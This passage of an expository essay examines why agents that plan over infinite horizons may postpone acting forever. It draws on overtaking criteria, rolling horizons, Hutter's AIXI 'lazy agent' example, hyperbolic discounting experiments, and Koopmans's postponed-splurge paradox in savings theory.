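If the lead keeps changing sign, one can average it over time. A policy is at least as good as another under *average overtaking*, which Veinott introduced in 1966, if the lower limit of

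(D(1) + D(2) + … + D(T))/T

is zero or more. In the three-state example, the lead alternates between 2 − c and −c, so its average approaches 1 − c. The agent should take the 2 if c is below 1 and take c if it is above 1, and at exactly 1 the two are equally good. In Brock's example the uneven stream's average lead is −1/12, which favours the steady one.

The other standard refinement, *1-optimality*, uses discounting but lets the discount factor approach 1. One policy is at least as good as another if the lower limit of the discounted difference between their rewards,

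β(u₁ − v₁) + β²(u₂ − v₂) + β³(u₃ − v₃) + …,

is zero or more as β approaches 1. In the three-state example this sum is β(2/(1+β) − c), which also approaches 1 − c. (Blackwell optimality is slightly more demanding, because it rules out even a shortfall that shrinks to zero.)

These refinements work well when there are finitely many states and actions. Denardo and Miller proved Veinott's conjecture that some stationary policy is always optimal under average overtaking in such problems. Lippman (1969) showed in *Criterion Equivalence in Discrete Dynamic Programming* that, in these problems, a policy is optimal under average overtaking exactly when it is 1-optimal.

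In the bounded cash-out, both refinements rank the dates the same way overtaking does. Acting in period 10 instead of period 9 gives a lead of 0 for eight periods, −9/10 for one period, and 1/110 from then on. The average lead is about 0.0081 after 1,000 periods and approaches 1/110, or about 0.0091. It first becomes positive after period 108, as in the permanent-income problem. The dates match because adding up the running totals of a single payment has the same effect as repeating the payment in every later period.

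With discounting, acting in period 10 is better than acting in period 9 once β exceeds 0.99, and the difference again approaches 1/110 as β approaches 1. There is a best date for any particular β, but under 1-optimality, β approaches 1 separately in each comparison, so the later date always ranks higher. Both refinements also rank never acting last.

The criteria agree because, whenever the lead has a limit, finite or infinite, its average and the discounted difference approach the same limit. The refinements can therefore break a deadlock only where the lead keeps fluctuating. The lead is constant from the second period on in the exchange argument. It grows without bound in the comparison between neighbouring levels and in the comparison between neighbouring dates in the permanent-income problem. So the earlier proofs carry over, and no policy is maximal under either refinement in any of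 the running examples.

### Leads that fade away

Some versions of overtaking don't require a fixed margin. A policy is *sporadic overtaking optimal* if no other policy is strictly ahead of it at every sufficiently long horizon. It may fall behind a rival repeatedly, as long as it always catches up again. Acting in period 9 of the bounded cash-out fails even this weak test, because acting in period 10 is ahead at every horizon of 10 or more periods.

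*Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to problems with finitely many states and actions, in which an agent wants to reach a target state. One policy overtakes another if, at every sufficiently long horizon, it is strictly more likely to have reached the target. If each action can lead to at most one state other than the target, there is a deterministic stationary policy that no other deterministic stationary policy overtakes.

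Without this condition, endless improvement can occur even in a finite problem. In one of their examples, an ordinary move reaches the target with probability 1/2. The agent may switch permanently to a routine that in effect tosses a fair coin before each move. As long as the coin lands tails, the agent makes an ordinary move. On the first head, the agent makes a special move that succeeds with probability 3/4, then a move that can't succeed, and then returns to ordinary moves.

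The special move only shifts some of the next move's chance of success one move earlier. Two ordinary moves together also have a 3/4 chance of success, so after a head the agent leads for one move and is then level. But the first head may come on any move after the switch, so at every horizon there is some chance that the agent is in the lead.

| Chance of having reached the target within | 1 move | 2 moves | 3 moves | 4 moves |
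|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch at move 1 | 0.6250 | 0.7813 | 0.8828 | 0.9395 |
| Switch at move 2 | 0.5000 | 0.8125 | 0.8906 | 0.9414 |
| Switch at move 3 | 0.5000 | 0.7500 | 0.9063 | 0.9453 |
| Never switch | 0.5000 | 0.7500 | 0.8750 | 0.9375 |

Switching one move later doubles the advantage over never switching, at every horizon from the new switching move on. Each switching date overtakes the one before it, and all of them overtake never switching. This is the pattern of the bounded cash-out with a finite number of states.

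Every policy in this problem, however, reaches the target with probability 1, so any advantage one policy has over another shrinks towards zero. Suppose reaching the target gives a one-time reward of 1. If overtaking requires a fixed margin, no policy overtakes any other, so all of them are optimal. The policies also tie under average overtaking and 1-optimality. An agent in this problem can reasonably stop worrying about when to act, whereas in the bounded cash-out an agent that acts in period 9 stays 1/110 behind forever.

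Counting leads that fade away can also produce strange preferences. In another example from Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues, one action has a 0.11 chance of reaching the target on every move, while the other has a 1/2 chance on the first move and 0.1 on each move after that. The second takes 6 moves on average, and the first about 9. Yet the first overtakes the second, because its slightly higher chance on later moves eventually makes up for the second's better start. It gets ahead at the 53rd move, by which point each action has only about a 0.002 chance of not having reached the target, and its lead never reaches 0.0001. I think this is a good reason to require a margin.

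Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues also show that the trouble in finite problems depends on special transition probabilities. If these are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, some stationary policy without randomisation overtakes every other stationary policy. By contrast, the bounded cash-out still has no maximal policy after any finite number of its payments are changed, provided that they all stay below 1.

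### Could a different criterion do better?

Perhaps some criterion that nobody has tried yet would treat early and late rewards alike and still find a best date. Jonsson approaches the general question through axioms, which are conditions on how an agent ranks streams of rewards. There are five:

- Monotonicity: a stream that is better in some period and worse in none is better overall.
- Anonymity: exchanging the rewards of two periods makes a stream neither better nor worse.
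- Consistency: suppose one replaces all rewards after period N by zero in both streams. If the first stream is then better for every sufficiently large N, it is at least as good as the second without the replacement.
- Independent future: putting the same reward in front of two streams, and so delaying both by one period, doesn't change their ranking.
- Invariance: adding the same stream to both doesn't change their ranking.

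Overtaking, average overtaking and 1-optimality satisfy all five axioms. Jonsson's first theorem shows that, when there are finitely many states and actions, a policy that is optimal among stationary policies under any ranking satisfying the axioms is also optimal among them under average overtaking. A new criterion that satisfied the axioms therefore could not recommend a stationary policy that average overtaking rules out.

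The proof reduces the comparison of two policies to a comparison between a stream and a delayed copy of itself. The first policy's leads form a stream, D(1), D(2), D(3) and so on. Delaying this stream by one period puts a 0 in front, and subtracting the delayed copy from the original gives the differences in reward. By invariance, the first policy is at least as good as the second exactly when the stream of leads is at least as good as its delayed copy. For policies with equal average rewards, the axioms allow this only if the leads average zero or more, which is the test that average overtaking applies. If the average rewards differ, the axioms require the agent to prefer the policy with the higher average.

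The theorem describes what an optimal policy must look like if there is one, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists, so it doesn't resolve procrastination problems. It also fails with infinitely many states, where 1-optimality satisfies the axioms but can select a policy that is not optimal under average overtaking.

The axioms themselves produce the endless ranking. Acting in period 9 gives a reward of 9/10 in that period and nothing in any other. By anonymity, receiving 9/10 in period 10 instead is exactly as good. Acting in period 10 gives 10/11 in that period, which is better by monotonicity. The same two steps show that acting at any date is worse than acting one period later. Never acting is worse than acting at any date, by monotonicity alone. The exchange in the collect-or-upgrade problem follows in the same way, since the agent moves a reward of 1 − 1/k to the next period and then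 raises it. In the permanent-income problem, accepting later brings a higher average income, which is enough to make it better under the five axioms.

So no ranking of reward streams that is transitive, monotone and anonymous gives either cash-out a best date. Discounting gives the bounded cash-out a best date only because it violates anonymity, making the same reward worth less when it arrives later. Average reward is anonymous but not monotone, so the slow climb can be optimal under it even though the agent would gain 1/6 from a single exchange.

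## Which ways of planning produce an agent that never acts?

An agent may never act even if it plans by a criterion that ranks never acting last. The trap in the optimality equation is one example. Others arise when an agent replaces an infinite future with a finite horizon so that it can plan.

### Plans for a fixed number of periods

If the bounded cash-out ended after T periods, the best plan would be to wait until the last period and take T/(T+1). *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) uses this problem, with the fractions shifted by one step, to show what happens as T goes to infinity. The best date moves later as T grows, so the limit of these plans is to wait in every period, which earns 0 even though the plans for large T earn almost 1.

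In the collect-or-upgrade problem, an agent with T periods should do all its upgrading first, since moving an upgrade ahead of a collection raises the amount collected. If it climbs to level k, it upgrades k − 1 times and collects in the other T − k + 1 periods, for a total of

(T − k + 1)(1 − 1/k) = T + 2 − k − (T + 1)/k

The two amounts that depend on k are k and (T + 1)/k. Their product is T + 1, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. The best level is therefore about √(T+1), and when that is a whole number, the total is (√(T+1) − 1)².

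| Periods available | 8 | 24 | 99 | 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best level | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| First collection in period | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Total reward | 4 | 16 | 81 | 9,801 |
| Average per period | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Each plan is right for an agent that has that many periods. But if the horizon is longer than 2,600 periods, the agent should still be upgrading in period 50, and for any other period, a long enough horizon means it should still be upgrading then too. As the horizon grows, the plans converge to upgrading forever, which earns nothing, even though their average rewards approach 1.

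### A window that moves with the agent

An agent that doesn't know how long it has could plan with a rolling horizon. In each period, it would find the best plan for a window of H periods, starting with the present one, and take that plan's first step. In the bounded cash-out, the best plan in period n is to act in the last period of the window, for a payoff of (n+H−1)/(n+H). In the next period, the window ends one period later, so the agent postpones acting again. If H is two or more, it never acts.

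*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes the case H = 2. In period 1 the agent prefers a reward of 2/3 in the next period to 1/2 now. In period 2 it prefers 3/4 in the next period to 2/3 now, and so on forever.

The same method works in the permanent-income problem. Accepting in period n brings H × n/(n+1) within the window, while accepting one period later brings (H−1) × (n+1)/(n+2). Accepting now is at least as good when

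(n+1)² ≥ H

In the collect-or-upgrade problem, an agent at level k compares H × (1 − 1/k) from collecting throughout the window with (H−1) × (1 − 1/(k+1)) from upgrading once and then collecting. Multiplying out gives

k² ≥ H

Later upgrades gain less than the first, so the agent stops upgrading once the square of its level reaches the window length. With a window of 100 periods, it accepts in period 9 of the permanent-income problem and settles at level 10 in collect-or-upgrade, as it does with a discount factor of 0.99. In the bounded cash-out, the agent also acts in period 9 with that discount factor, but it waits forever with the window of 100.

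With upgrades or a permanent income, each period the agent waits is one in which it could have collected. The cash-out differs because a payment at the end of the window counts as much as one at the beginning, so the agent loses nothing by waiting until then.

Chess programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead, which is also a rolling horizon. Lattimore and Hutter think serious failures are rare there, presumably because most strategic games don't reward delay in this way.

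### Why the agent changes its plan

An agent is time-consistent if it never wants to depart from its earlier plan. Lattimore and Hutter show that this is guaranteed exactly when the weights the agent gives to future dates in any later period equal the weights it gave those dates in period 1, multiplied by a constant. Suppose an agent is indifferent in period 1 between a payment on one date and a payment on another. If the ratio between the two dates' weights later changes, the agent will come to prefer one of the payments. Had the other payment been slightly larger, the agent would have chosen it in period 1 and later reversed its choice.

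A window of two periods fails this test. In period 1 the agent gives period 2 a weight of 1 and period 3 a weight of 0, but in period 2 it gives both a weight of 1. A fixed lifetime passes because the last date that counts never moves. Strotz showed in the 1950s that if the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, only exponential discounting passes. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that small inconsistencies do limited damage, so rounding errors in a discount factor can't make an agent waste everything.

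*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes time inconsistency to bad planning, in which the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions. Lattimore and Hutter treat the case where the agent predicts these actions correctly as a game between its selves at different dates.

In the bounded cash-out with a window of two, the self in period n should act if the next self will wait, and otherwise wait. A consistent set of predictions therefore alternates between acting and waiting, so the agent acts in period 1 or period 2. With a window of H, the periods in which a self would act are exactly H apart, so the agent acts by period H. Its payoff is between 1/2 and H/(H+1), depending on which pattern it expects. Its preferences don't determine which pattern that is, but any of them is better than waiting forever.

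### Immortal agents are lazy

Marcus Hutter had met the problem earlier, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), which describes two idealised agents. AIμ knows the true probabilities with which its environment responds to its actions, and it maximises its expected total reward over a lifetime of m periods. AIξ, better known as AIXI, doesn't know its environment, so it considers every computable one and gives more weight to those that a shorter program can describe. No computer can carry out AIξ's calculation exactly, so it serves as a theoretical standard.

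In a passage headed "Immortal agents are lazy", Hutter imagines an agent that earns l days of holiday by first working √l days in a row. A day of work gives a reward of 0 and a day of earned holiday gives 1. An agent with a lifetime of m days should work for s days and rest for the remaining s², where

s + s² = m

With a lifetime of 110 days, the agent works for 10 days and rests for 100. Splitting the work reduces the total rest, because the length of a holiday grows with the square of the number of days worked without a break. Two stretches of 7 days would leave 96 days of rest. An agent that always worked for 2 days and then took 4 off would rest for only about two thirds of its life.

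AIμ works for roughly the first √m days, so the longer its lifetime m, the later its first holiday. If the lifetime goes to infinity, AIμ works forever and earns 0, the worst possible result, even though it knows everything about the environment. AIξ would discover the rule after some experimenting and then probably do the same.

A rolling horizon does better here. With a window of 110 days, the agent works for 11 days and then starts its holiday. By then it has earned 121 days off, more than the window covers, so another day's work would only replace a day of rest within the window.

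### Could the agent maximise its average instead?

An agent that cares about its long-run average has a very good policy available. It can work 1 day and rest 1, work 2 and rest 4, work 3 and rest 9, and so on. After N rounds it has worked N(N+1)/2 days and rested N(N+1)(2N+1)/6, so its average reward is

(2N + 1)/(2N + 4)

This is 0.875 after 10 rounds and about 0.985 after 100. The average could still drop during a stretch of work, but a result in Hutter's 2006 paper rules out a lasting drop. The result requires only that each holiday become very long compared with the stretches of work on either side. The average therefore converges to 1, and the policy is optimal under average reward, as is the slow climb in collect-or-upgrade.

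The agent won't necessarily follow this policy. Hutter objects that the average ignores any finite number of periods. Working today and starting the first round tomorrow therefore also gives an average of 1, and the same is true tomorrow. An agent that checks each day only whether its next action fits some optimal policy can therefore work forever. To earn anything, it has to choose one schedule and keep to it.

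Hutter also considers the differential gain, which compares policies by the reward that remains after subtracting the long-run average. It can distinguish between policies with equal averages, but it may oscillate forever in the general environments he studies.

### Horizons that grow with age

Hutter also discusses other remedies. Planning for a known lifetime gives the right answer, but people rarely know the lifetime in advance, since how long they run an agent often depends on how well it performs. Exponential discounting makes the agent act but introduces an arbitrary time scale, about 100 periods when β = 0.99, and letting β approach 1 brings back the problem of never acting.

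The third remedy is a horizon that grows with the agent's age. Hutter remarks that people seldom plan ahead for much longer than they have lived. In collect-or-upgrade, suppose the agent's window in period t is t periods long. It upgrades whenever the square of its level is below t, so from level 2 on it collects 2k − 2 times at level k before moving up. Its average reward approaches 1 through replanning alone, without a clock-based schedule. In the bounded cash-out, however, the window in period 1 covers only that period, so the agent acts at once and gets only 1/2. If every window were one period longer, the agent would wait forever.

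A window can also grow too quickly. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* warns that planning up to period t² in period t can lead to very poor performance, as happens in collect-or-upgrade. The window is then t² − t + 1 periods long, so the agent collects in period t only if it has reached level t by then. After collecting once, it is at level t − 1. Each later upgrade raises its level by one, but t also increases by one, so the agent stays one level short and never collects again.

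Discounting by date avoids the constant replanning. A reward in period t gets the same weight no matter when the agent decides, so the agent is time-consistent. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines discounting this way. One weighting in Hutter's 2006 paper gives period t a weight of 1/(t(t+1)). The weights from period t onwards add up to 1/t, and half of that falls in the first t of those periods, so the agent's effective horizon equals its age.

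Under this weighting, the best policy in collect-or-upgrade moves up from level k in period 2k² − 1 or, equally well, one period earlier. It leaves level 10 in period 199 and level 100 in period 19,999, and its average reward approaches 1. But the agent is short-sighted in early periods. Accepting in period n of the permanent-income problem is worth 1/n × n/(n+1) = 1/(n+1), so the agent accepts in period 1 and receives 1/2 forever. It also takes the bounded cash-out in period 1. The weighting prevents endless waiting, but where the first choice is final, the agent gets little more than half of what it could have received by waiting longer.

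Hutter favours an even slower discount. He weights period t by 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the number t. The effective horizon then grows faster than any computable function.

He was unsure how much this matters. A huge but simply described lifetime, such as 2^(2^16), might be good enough. But in the holiday example, an agent with that many days would work for about 2^32,768 of them, a number with 9,865 digits, before its first day off. He also conjectured that an infinite lifetime would cause no trouble in environments where early actions don't have such distant consequences. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) still lists the choice of lifetime as an open question. An infinite lifetime works for certain special classes of environment, but AIXI's mixture of environments belongs to none of them.

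### Hyperbolic discounting

Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting fits this pattern. It weights a reward τ periods away by 1/(1 + κτ), where a larger κ means more impatience. An extra period of delay therefore matters less the further away the reward is.

In the unbounded cash-out that pays n in period n, an agent in period n values acting after a further τ periods at

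(n + τ)/(1 + κτ)

*Why wait?* (2026) stresses that a decision to wait depends on how discounting compares with the growth of the reward. Here, that means comparing n with 1/κ. Dividing the numerator and denominator by κ shows that the value is proportional to (n + τ)/(1/κ + τ). Waiting adds the same amount to the top and the bottom, which pushes the fraction towards 1. The value therefore rises with waiting if n is below 1/κ, because the fraction starts below 1, and falls if n is above 1/κ. The table shows the values for κ = 0.1, where 1/κ is 10.

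| Further delay | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in period 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| Value in period 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Value in period 20 | 20 | 19.1 | 15 | 10.9 | 10 |

Before period 10 every later date looks better, so the agent has no best plan and keeps waiting. In period 10 it is indifferent, and after that it acts at once. It therefore collects 10 or 11, although in period 1 it would have much preferred to wait until period 101. Its inconsistency keeps it from waiting forever, because it grows more impatient once a payment is within reach and no longer wants to wait.

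Hyperbolic discounting can also cause endless delay when small immediate rewards compete with a large distant one. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested for this in the AIXIjs simulator, using a version of AIμ, an agent that knows the rules of its environment. In each of 200 periods, the agent could take a reward of 4 or make one of six consecutive moves towards a reward of 1,000. Always pursuing the large reward earned 33,000 in total, and always taking the small one earned 792.

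With exponential discounting, the agent took the small rewards for discount factors up to 0.4 and pursued the large ones from 0.6 upwards. At 0.5 it switched erratically between the two, which Lamont and colleagues attributed to planning errors. For hyperbolic discounting, they varied κ from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.2. The agent pursued the large reward when κ was below 1.8 and took the small ones from 1.8 upwards. At 1.8, it planned in each of the 200 periods to take one more small reward and then set off for the large one, but it never set off.

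However, the agent planned approximately, using a tree search that samples possible futures, and exact calculation gives a different answer. With κ = 1.8, setting off at once is worth 1,000/(1 + 1.8 × 5) = 100, while taking one small reward first is worth about 89. With κ = 3, setting off at once is still better, at about 63 compared with 57. The search had to find six identical moves in a row by sampling, which probably explains much of the result.

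Exact planning also produces the same behaviour at higher values of κ. With κ = 10 and the experiment's ten-period horizon, setting off at once is worth about 19.6, setting off after one small reward 20.4, and after two 18.4. The agent faces the same choice in the next period, so it always plans to set off one period later and never sets off.

Lamont and colleagues also tested a discount based on the date, which weights rewards in period t by 1/t^1.01. The agent took small rewards for about 100 periods, then a mix of small and large ones, and finally only large ones, earning 15,412 in total. It never broke a plan, but because it was short-sighted early on, it earned less than half of what it could have.

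Other models of procrastination limit how long the delay can last. In the Kleinberg–Oren model, an agent moves through a network of tasks towards a goal and overweights immediate effort. The network has no loops, so the agent can't delay forever, but it may take a route that requires more effort than necessary, or give up. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) studies how someone else could alter such a network so that the agent completes the important tasks and reaches the goal.

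In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, recent work tries to keep hyperbolic weights without producing plans that the agent later abandons. According to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), an attempt by Fedus and colleagues in 2019 overlooked that the best action under such weights depends on the date as well as the state. In the paper's experiment, a time-consistent method learned faster and earned more reward. In the AIXIjs problem with κ = 10, an agent that kept its original weights would take one small reward and then set off as planned. In the unbounded cash-out, the same consistency would do harm. Under the weights of period 1, every date is worse than the next, so the agent would never develop the impatience that otherwise makes it act around period 10.

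## Does the same problem arise in saving and investment?

Economists encountered the same problem in the 1960s, in the theory of how much a society should save. If investments keep growing and later welfare counts as much as present welfare, spending later always does more good than spending now, so a society that follows this reasoning never spends anything. In *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, Shiell (2005) traces the problem's name, "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge", to a 1967 paper by Tjalling Koopmans.

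### A fund that grows by 5 per cent

Suppose a charitable foundation has a fund of 1 that grows by 5 per cent each period. It must spend the whole fund in a single period, and the resulting welfare is the square root of the amount spent, so quadrupling the spending only doubles the welfare.

| Spend everything in period | 1 | 11 | 51 | 101 | never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount spent | 1 | 1.63 | 11.5 | 131.5 | 0 |
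| Welfare | 1 | 1.28 | 3.39 | 11.5 | 0 |

Each period of waiting multiplies welfare by the square root of 1.05, or about 1.0247. This makes the problem equivalent to the variant of the unbounded cash-out that pays g^n, with g = 1.0247 and a slightly smaller first payment. If β exceeds 1/1.0247, or about 0.976, waiting another period always improves the outcome, so no date is best.

A ceiling on welfare would change this. If spending an amount c produced welfare of c/(c+1), welfare would always be below 1, and the agent would have a best date to spend for any β below 1, as in the bounded cash-out.

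Requiring the agent to spend everything at once is artificial. With square-root welfare, spending 1 in each of two periods yields 2, while spending 2 in one period yields only 1.41. An agent that could spread its spending would therefore do so, which can lead to endless delay even when savings don't grow.

### Eating a cake in ever thinner slices

An agent has a cake of size 1 that neither grows nor spoils, and its welfare in each period is the square root of the slice it eats. If it divides the cake evenly over N periods, its total welfare is

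N × √(1/N) = √N

Ten thousand periods therefore give a total of 100, and a hundred periods only 10. Spreading the cake further is always better, but the slices shrink towards zero, and the limit of these plans is to eat nothing. Here the agent can take its first bite in period 1 and still do better by making every bite smaller.

Adding up all rewards produces some odd optimal policies here. An agent that eats 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on uses exactly one cake, and its total reward is infinite. But the total grows very slowly, reaching only about 4.6 after 100 periods and 13.8 after a million. Average reward can't distinguish between policies, because no policy can collect more than √T in T periods, so every policy, including eating nothing, has a long-run average of zero.

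No policy is maximal under the overtaking criterion. Whenever two slices differ in size, evening them out raises the running total by a fixed amount from the later date on. A maximal policy would therefore need equal slices in every period forever, and with a finite cake those slices can only be zero. But an agent that eats anything at all overtakes one that eats nothing. David Gale's cake-eating problem, which Brock cited, is an example.

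With discounting, the agent does have a best policy. A crumb added to a slice of size s raises welfare in proportion to 1/√s, and under the best policy the agent can't gain by moving a crumb from one period to the next. The square root of the slice must therefore shrink by a factor of β each period, so the slice itself shrinks by β². For the slices to add up to 1, the first has to be

1 − β²

and the total discounted welfare is then 1/√(1 − β²). With β = 0.99, the agent eats about 2 per cent of the remaining cake in every period, for a total of about 7.1. With β = 0.9999 it eats only 0.02 per cent each period, for a total of about 71. As β approaches 1, the best policies converge to eating nothing.

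A minimum slice also stops the endless spreading. Koopmans's *Proof for a Case where Discounting Advances the Doomsday* studies a population that lives on a finite resource and dies out when it is gone. If the resource has size R and survival requires at least r per period, the population can survive for at most R/r periods. A cake of 1 with a minimum slice of 0.01 lasts for at most 100 periods, and without discounting the best plan is to eat the minimum in all 100. With β = 0.99 and a welfare of zero once the cake is gone, the agent begins with slices of about 0.016, and the cake runs out after 93 periods.

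The fund is a cake in disguise. To see this, measure the spending in each period by the share of the original fund that it uses up. A share s left until period n has grown to s × 1.05^(n−1), which produces welfare of √s × 1.0247^(n−1). An agent with discount factor β therefore faces the cake problem with a factor of β × 1.0247. If that product is below 1, its best first-period spending is

1 − 1.05β²

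This is 5.2 per cent of the fund for β = 0.95, 1.2 per cent for β = 0.97 and 0.18 per cent for β = 0.975. Above 0.976 there is again no best plan, even though the agent is free to spread its spending.

Without discounting, a best plan exists if the agent has a fixed number of periods, but it saves nearly everything at the start.

| Periods available | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the fund spent in period 1 | 8.0% | 0.48% | 0.038% | 0.0003% |

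Under the 100-period plan, spending rises by about 10 per cent each period and reaches six times the original fund in the last period. As the horizon grows, first-period spending falls towards zero. The economist Potužák, citing a 1981 paper by Olson and Bailey, likewise concludes that compound interest over an infinite horizon reduces present consumption to a negligible level, or to the subsistence minimum if people need one.

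### A growing economy and a growing population

Koopmans's argument doesn't need the strong assumption that the return stays at 5 per cent for ever. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* (1965), he presented the argument for an economy where each addition to capital per worker raises output by less than the one before. The economy produces one good, which people can consume or use as capital. Technology stays the same, and the labour force grows at a constant rate.

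Such an economy can maintain consumption per head for ever only up to a maximum, which economists call the golden rule level. Suppose output per head is the square root of capital per head, and the population grows by 2 per cent a year. To keep capital per head at k, the economy has to invest 0.02k per head for its new members, which leaves √k − 0.02k to consume. Consumption is greatest when k is 625. The economy then produces 25 per head, invests 12.5 and consumes 12.5. At that level, one more unit of capital yields 2 per cent a year, the same as the population growth rate.

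Koopmans compared paths of consumption by the welfare of an average person at each date, discounted at a constant rate. A rate of zero gives infinite totals, so he adapted a device Frank Ramsey had used in 1928. He added up the difference between welfare at each date and welfare under the golden rule. As Shiell explains, this total is finite for some paths and minus infinity for all others, so one can look for the best path among those with a finite total.

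An optimum does exist under this criterion, even without discounting. An economy that starts with the golden rule's capital keeps it, and one that starts with less builds up capital toward that level. Ramsey had found an optimum for a population of constant size. He used a state he called bliss instead of the golden rule. In that state, either consumers want nothing more or additional capital produces nothing.

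Cai and Nitta, in *Treating the Future Equally*, find an optimum in a model with a fixed number of identical households and a limit on the capital that production can maintain. They take the best undiscounted plan for T periods and let T grow. Under two conditions, the plans converge to a path that is optimal under the overtaking criterion. The same procedure leads to eating nothing in the cake problem and to saving everything in the fund.

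The paradox appears when each person, rather than each date, has to count equally. A discount rate of zero on average welfare gives a generation of a billion people the same total weight as a generation of ten billion, so each member of the larger one counts for a tenth as much. Giving everyone equal weight means multiplying average welfare by population size. If the population grows by 2 per cent a year, this is the same as discounting average welfare at minus 2 per cent. Koopmans found that zero is the smallest discount rate for which an optimal path exists, so there is no optimal path when everyone in an ever-growing population has equal weight.

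Suppose everyone in the golden-rule economy gives up a small amount of consumption this year and the planner invests it at 2 per cent. In a hundred years the investment will have grown to about seven times its size, but so will the population, so there will be just enough to give each person the same small amount. The gain roughly cancels the loss if only average welfare matters, but if every person counts, about seven times as many people gain as lost. After two hundred years, more than fifty times as many gain, so the planner should put off the splurge again. Shiell assumes that each person's welfare has an upper limit, but the problem remains because the population grows without limit.

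Shiell's own proof turns this into a problem about choosing a date. The planner picks a date by which the economy must have the golden rule's capital, and people consume at the golden-rule level from then on. If the date is late enough, the best plan has people accumulate more capital than the golden rule requires and then consume the excess just before the date. Shiell shows that choosing a slightly later date always produces a plan that overtakes the earlier one. The best plans for finite horizons have the same defect. Each plan uses up all the capital by the end of its horizon, but as the horizon grows, the plans approach a path on which people save everything and consume nothing.

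A planner who weights welfare by population must discount each person's welfare by at least the population growth rate to restore an optimum. At a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, someone living a century from now counts for about a seventh as much as someone living today.

### Does the paradox justify discounting?

Koopmans thought his result placed "mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought". He rejected the idea that one can settle on ethical principles before asking what the economy can produce, because doing so may lead one "to search for a nonexistent optimum". Many economists have since treated some discounting of future welfare as unavoidable, although Ramsey had called it "ethically indefensible". Hammond and Stern (2020) describe Kenneth Arrow as accepting, perhaps reluctantly, Koopmans's related 1960 argument that no ranking of a sufficiently wide range of infinite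 streams can treat all generations equally. Hammond and Stern avoid the difficulty by deriving an equal-weight criterion for a finite population.

One problem with discounting for this reason is that the rate doesn't depend on what anyone owes to future people. In the fund example, β can be at most about 0.976, so welfare a hundred periods away can count for at most 9 per cent of welfare today. If the fund grew by 8 per cent instead of 5, that welfare could count for at most 2 per cent. Future people would thus matter less if the investment opportunity were better, which seems strange.

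The paradox also combines two problems: no best plan exists, and the present generation has to give up almost everything. Knowing when the world will end would solve only the first. With 100 periods left, the fund has a best plan, but that plan spends just 0.038 per cent of the fund in the first period. If the date is uncertain, the risk of the world ending can act like a discount factor, but it has to be large enough for a best plan to exist. For the fund, a constant risk of 3 per cent per period is enough, but 1 per cent is not.

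The political theorist Matthew Rendall rejects both complaints. His first argument, in *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness*, is factual. He doubts that material investment benefits people for many centuries, and asks whether we would be much better off if the ancient Greeks or Romans had invested more. Arithmetic supports his doubt about the fund, which would grow by a factor of more than 10^42 over 2,000 years at 5 per cent a year. Koopmans's version doesn't require such returns, but it depends on the population growing forever. At 2 per cent a year, the population would be more than 10^17 times as large after 2,000 years. If it eventually stopped growing, weighting each person equally would no longer give later dates ever more weight, and the problem would be closer to Ramsey's.

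Rendall's second argument is that the paradox "solves itself". Moral rules must apply to everyone in a relevantly similar position, so if we ought to invest nearly all our income, every later generation ought to do so too. The result would be permanent poverty, which no plausible theory could require. I think this argument works against endless saving. As in the trap in the optimality equation, each generation's reason for saving assumes that a later generation will spend the money, and if they all follow the same reasoning, none will.

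It doesn't tell a generation how much to save, though. Suppose every generation has to spend the same share of the fund and leave the rest to grow. Spending 2 per cent starts out worse than spending 4 per cent, but its running total is ahead from period 63 on, and the lead grows without limit. Spending 1 per cent overtakes both. Spending nothing is the worst rule, so requiring everyone to follow the same rule leads to another procrastination problem.

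Rendall's third argument is better suited to this difficulty. He accepts that in theory it could be best for us to impoverish ourselves to give rich people in the future small benefits. But, following the philosopher R. M. Hare, he distinguishes this judgement about outcomes from the rules people should live by. He argues that telling people to live this way would have terrible results, so in practice they should aim for a decent standard of living in every generation.

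In a later talk, *Discounting, aggregation and the ecological fallacy (CCCR2018)*, Rendall (2019) proposed ignoring benefits to future people who would be much better off than us in any case. This would remove the reason to save for a future splurge by the rich. Harm from climate change or nuclear war would still count in full, however distant, if it left later generations worse off than we are.

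### Ruling out the splurge

Shiell keeps equal weight for every person but lets the planner choose only sustainable paths, which he defines as those where consumption never falls. This rules out a splurge, because it runs down capital and consumption has to fall afterward. Among the sustainable paths, any that reaches the golden rule overtakes any that doesn't, and Shiell proves that a best path to the golden rule exists. A poor economy saves and raises its consumption gradually to the golden-rule level, where it stays.

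Shiell also builds the restriction into the criterion by counting any departure from golden-rule welfare as bad, above or below. A poor economy still has a reason to consume less at first, because saving lets it consume more later. He defends the criterion as a contract between generations in which early ones save and later ones take no more than they can pass on.

However, the criterion can favour a path on which everyone is worse off. In Shiell's example, consumption alternates between one unit below the golden rule and one unit above it. Suppose the planner takes away a tiny amount in each bad period and throws away the extra unit in each good one. Everyone has less, but the total departure from the golden rule is smaller, so the criterion ranks this new path higher. Shiell accepts this consequence, but he is more troubled that the criterion depends on what the economy can produce, since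 one might expect an ethical principle to hold whatever the technology.

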